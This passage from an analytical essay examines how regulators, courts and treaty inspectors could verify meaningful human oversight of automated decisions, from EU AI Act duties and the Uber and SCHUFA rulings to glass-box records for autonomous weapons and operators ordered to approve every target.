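| Assign competent people with authority (Article 26) | Lets the overseer examine the action and reach her own verdict | No particular record |
| Record events and keep the logs (Articles 12 and 26) | Could show that the key was used, if the log includes approvals | Logs kept for at least six months |
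| Have two people confirm a biometric match (Article 14(5)) | Requires two people to examine the match and reach separate verdicts | Their identities in the log |

None of these duties requires a signed approval or evidence that the named person was at the screen, though a cautious company can keep more records than they require. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart isn't an oversight control. It recommends evidence of who the reviewer is, what she may decide, when she must intervene, whom she should alert, and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. But a company that has told Dana to confirm everything could still assemble a convincing file of such evidence.

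The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the Act's high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the areas listed above, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that these amendments are in force.

A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. If a provider first sells its screening software in November 2027, Dana's company could buy the same model, unchanged, in 2029 and remain exempt. The amendments left the wording of the oversight duties unchanged but softened a separate duty to train staff about AI. Companies must now support their employees' learning but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific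 level.

Even once the duties apply, it is unclear how an authority would test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. One is a checklist, which covers, for example, whether the overseer has received training and has a stop button. Checklists are cheap, but a company can tick every box without effective oversight.

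The alternative is to observe overseers for a set period and measure whether they notice bad outputs and override them correctly. This gives much better evidence, but it requires experts in such studies, and the results may not apply to other workplaces. It is also unclear whether each software update or change of staff would require a new test. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

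As with tests in a supervised room, Dana could also do well while somebody is watching and go back to confirming rejections without reading them the next day. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers will follow. Those could recommend stronger evidence, such as signed receipts filed with an outsider, but the Commission's guidelines aren't binding.

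### Real and nominal reviewers in data-protection law

Token reviewers are a more familiar problem in data-protection law, because a company can benefit from having one. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. If Dana's name is on each rejection, her company can argue that the decision wasn't solely automated, so Article 22 doesn't apply.

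The AI Act doesn't create the same incentive. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines confirm that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system counts as high-risk.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether human involvement was real in Uber's decisions to deactivate four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the company said that software detected the fraud and two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Internal rules required these employees to consider facts besides the software's findings.

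For three of the drivers, the court didn't accept that a person had really made the decision. Uber hadn't explained how its employees had influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or asked for their side. Turner (2023), a note from a barristers' chambers, quotes the court as saying the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". A lower court had sided with Uber on this point, so judges can disagree about how much to trust a company's description of its own process.

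The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had held a personal interview before deactivating the account. Nobody disputed that the interview took place, and the court found it plausible enough that a person had intervened.

A prepared, colluding reviewer would probably have satisfied the court. Uber lost for lack of evidence, and much of the missing evidence would have been easy to fabricate. Two employees who had decided nothing could have written a page of reasons about each driver, and today a language model could write those pages for them. An interview is harder to fabricate because the driver can deny that it happened, but it shows only that somebody spoke to the driver. The interviewer could have confirmed whatever the software had found, regardless of what the driver said.

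The law can at least impose financial penalties on companies that don't explain their automated decisions. The appeal court had also ordered Uber to give drivers meaningful information about such decisions. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, an account by the drivers' union ADCU, reports that a court later penalised the company for failing to do so, with another €4,000 due for each further day of non-compliance. An explanation gives the driver something specific to challenge, though a colluding reviewer can prepare the explanation too.

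The EU Court of Justice relied on a different kind of evidence in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, namely how banks acted on credit scores. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts, and banks use the scores when deciding on loans. The agency argued that the banks made the decisions and it only supplied a number. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

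A pattern of outcomes is harder to fake than written reasons because overruling the system has consequences. Suppose the screening system rejects 1,000 applicants and Dana would otherwise confirm them all. To look independent, she could overturn 50 rejections at random, but her company would then have to hold 50 interviews it didn't want. A bank that did the same would have to make 50 loans it considered risky. The interviews would cost Dana's company little, but the bank might lose a lot of money on the loans.

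High agreement with the software doesn't prove that a review was superficial. If the software is right 99% of the time, a careful and competent reviewer should agree with it about 99% of the time.

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. In its guidance, the data-protection regulator says reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation, and should consider all the available data. The regulator warns that if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated.

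This would catch a careless reviewer who keeps no notes, but it would not reliably catch Dana if she files plausible reasons for each rejection and occasionally overturns one, even if a chatbot wrote the reasons and she chose the exceptions at random.

### When the deployer is a state

A court could order Uber to explain itself and fine it for refusing. No one has that power over a state that runs AI weapons, and the verifier may be a rival state with only a treaty to rely on.

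On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Trump and Xi agreed to keep military AI under human control, but Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. ("SI" is short for superintelligence.) Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that, by China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the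 agreement will work.

A promise to keep humans "involved" in decisions to attack sets a weak standard to verify. A government could order officers to press a button whenever a machine recommends an attack and still plausibly claim to have kept its promise, because the officers would be involved in the decision. "Control" suggests that the officer's own judgement matters, but neither word specifies what evidence the other side should ask for.

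Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed a way to collect such evidence. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts that campaigns for limits on robotic weapons. The treaty they proposed would ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, with narrow exceptions for defences, such as missile interceptors, that must act faster than people can.

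Remotely controlled weapons would remain legal, which creates a problem for inspectors. Switching such a weapon to full autonomy could take only a change in software, and Gubrud and Altmann considered it virtually impossible to verify that no such option exists. They therefore proposed checking individual attacks afterwards:

1. The operator and the responsible commander each carry a physical key that contains an identity code. The weapon doesn't work without the keys.
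2. The operator's console records what the screen showed, the commands it received, and a video that includes the operator's hands on the controls. The portion just before and during the attack command becomes the record R, which the state keeps.
3. A "glass box" at the console stores the hash H(R) and the time of the command, t₁. The name contrasts with a black box, because everyone may know the hardware and software inside.
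4. The console's box sends both values to a second glass box on the weapon. That box separately records the time of firing, t₂.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly check the boxes and collect the hashes and times.
6. If an attack looks suspicious, the organisation asks the state for R. It computes the hash of the file it receives, compares it with the stored hash, and checks that t₁ is earlier than t₂.

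Suppose the operator gave the command at 10:04:07 and the missile left at 10:04:09. If the state later edited the video, even by one bit, its hash would not match the one stored at 10:04:07. The state therefore can't make up a human decision after somebody complains. It also needn't reveal its military secrets in advance, because nobody can reconstruct the video from the hash.

A thief who broke into the organisation's database could still learn the time of every attack, which might interest an enemy, although Gubrud and Altmann expected the thief to find only "strings of gibberish".

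Gubrud and Altmann argue in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that such records, inspections and national intelligence should together be enough to deter cheating. They may be right about a state that wants to use fully autonomous weapons in secret, but a state that keeps its operators at their consoles and tells them what to decide is harder to deter.

### Operators who follow orders to approve

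Suppose a state orders its operators to approve every target the machine selects. Each operator sits at the right console with the right key, looks at the screen for two seconds and presses the button. The glass boxes work correctly, every hash matches, and every command comes before its shot.

| Claim | What the sealed record shows |
|---|---|
| The key was used | The system received the operator's identity code |
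| The named person was present | Somebody's hands were on the controls |
| The true action was shown | What the state's equipment recorded from the screen |
| The person examined it | How long the target was on the screen, if the recording covers that time |
| The verdict was the person's own | Nothing |

Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove which person gave a command. A more basic limit is that a hash protects a record only against later changes. If the state controls the camera and the console, it could feed the glass box a staged or computer-generated video from the start, and the box would seal it just as it would a real one. Inspectors could make this harder by controlling the sensors as well, but the armed forces would then have to accept foreign equipment that monitors their operators.

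The order to approve everything is an even larger problem because the state doesn't need to forge anything. Gubrud and Altmann's standard requires the commander to have enough information to tell combatants from civilians and to weigh the expected harm, without relying on the machine's assessment, and to hold fire otherwise. An operation that follows the machine blindly violates this standard. But a quick, honest decision and an obedient one can produce the same record, and then no analysis of the record can tell them apart.

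Some disagreement also remains about what the standard should be. *ICRAC Releases New Report on Meaningful Human Control* (Asaro, 2019) announced an ICRAC paper by Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini on what makes human control of weapons "meaningful". Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents an American and a Chinese view of steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. With a clearer standard, inspectors would know what to look for, but that alone wouldn't let them see an operator's reasons.

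The treaty organisation might be able to detect the crudest rubber-stamping from the timestamps. If it could link them to individual consoles, it might find that one console had issued 300 attack commands in an hour, or one every 12 seconds. As with Cigna's 1.2-second reviews, this pace would show, without anyone opening a video, that nobody had carefully assessed each target. But the state could spread the same commands over 20 consoles, giving each operator four minutes per target, and still tell all 20 operators to approve them.

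The stronger methods available for Dana would be hard to use between rival armies. A regulator can plant faulty invoices in a company's queue and have the bank stop the payments, but an army is unlikely to let a rival plant false targets in its weapons systems, choose its operators, or supervise the room where they work.

A treaty partner would therefore have to look for evidence of the order itself, which has to reach many people, any of whom might report it or leave a copy behind. Gubrud and Altmann propose that each member state make its soldiers and citizens responsible for refusing to take part in violations and for reporting them. One leaked instruction to "approve all targets" could reveal more than thousands of sealed records. But a state willing to give that instruction may also punish soldiers who report it, so a treaty partner can't conclude from silence that no order exists.
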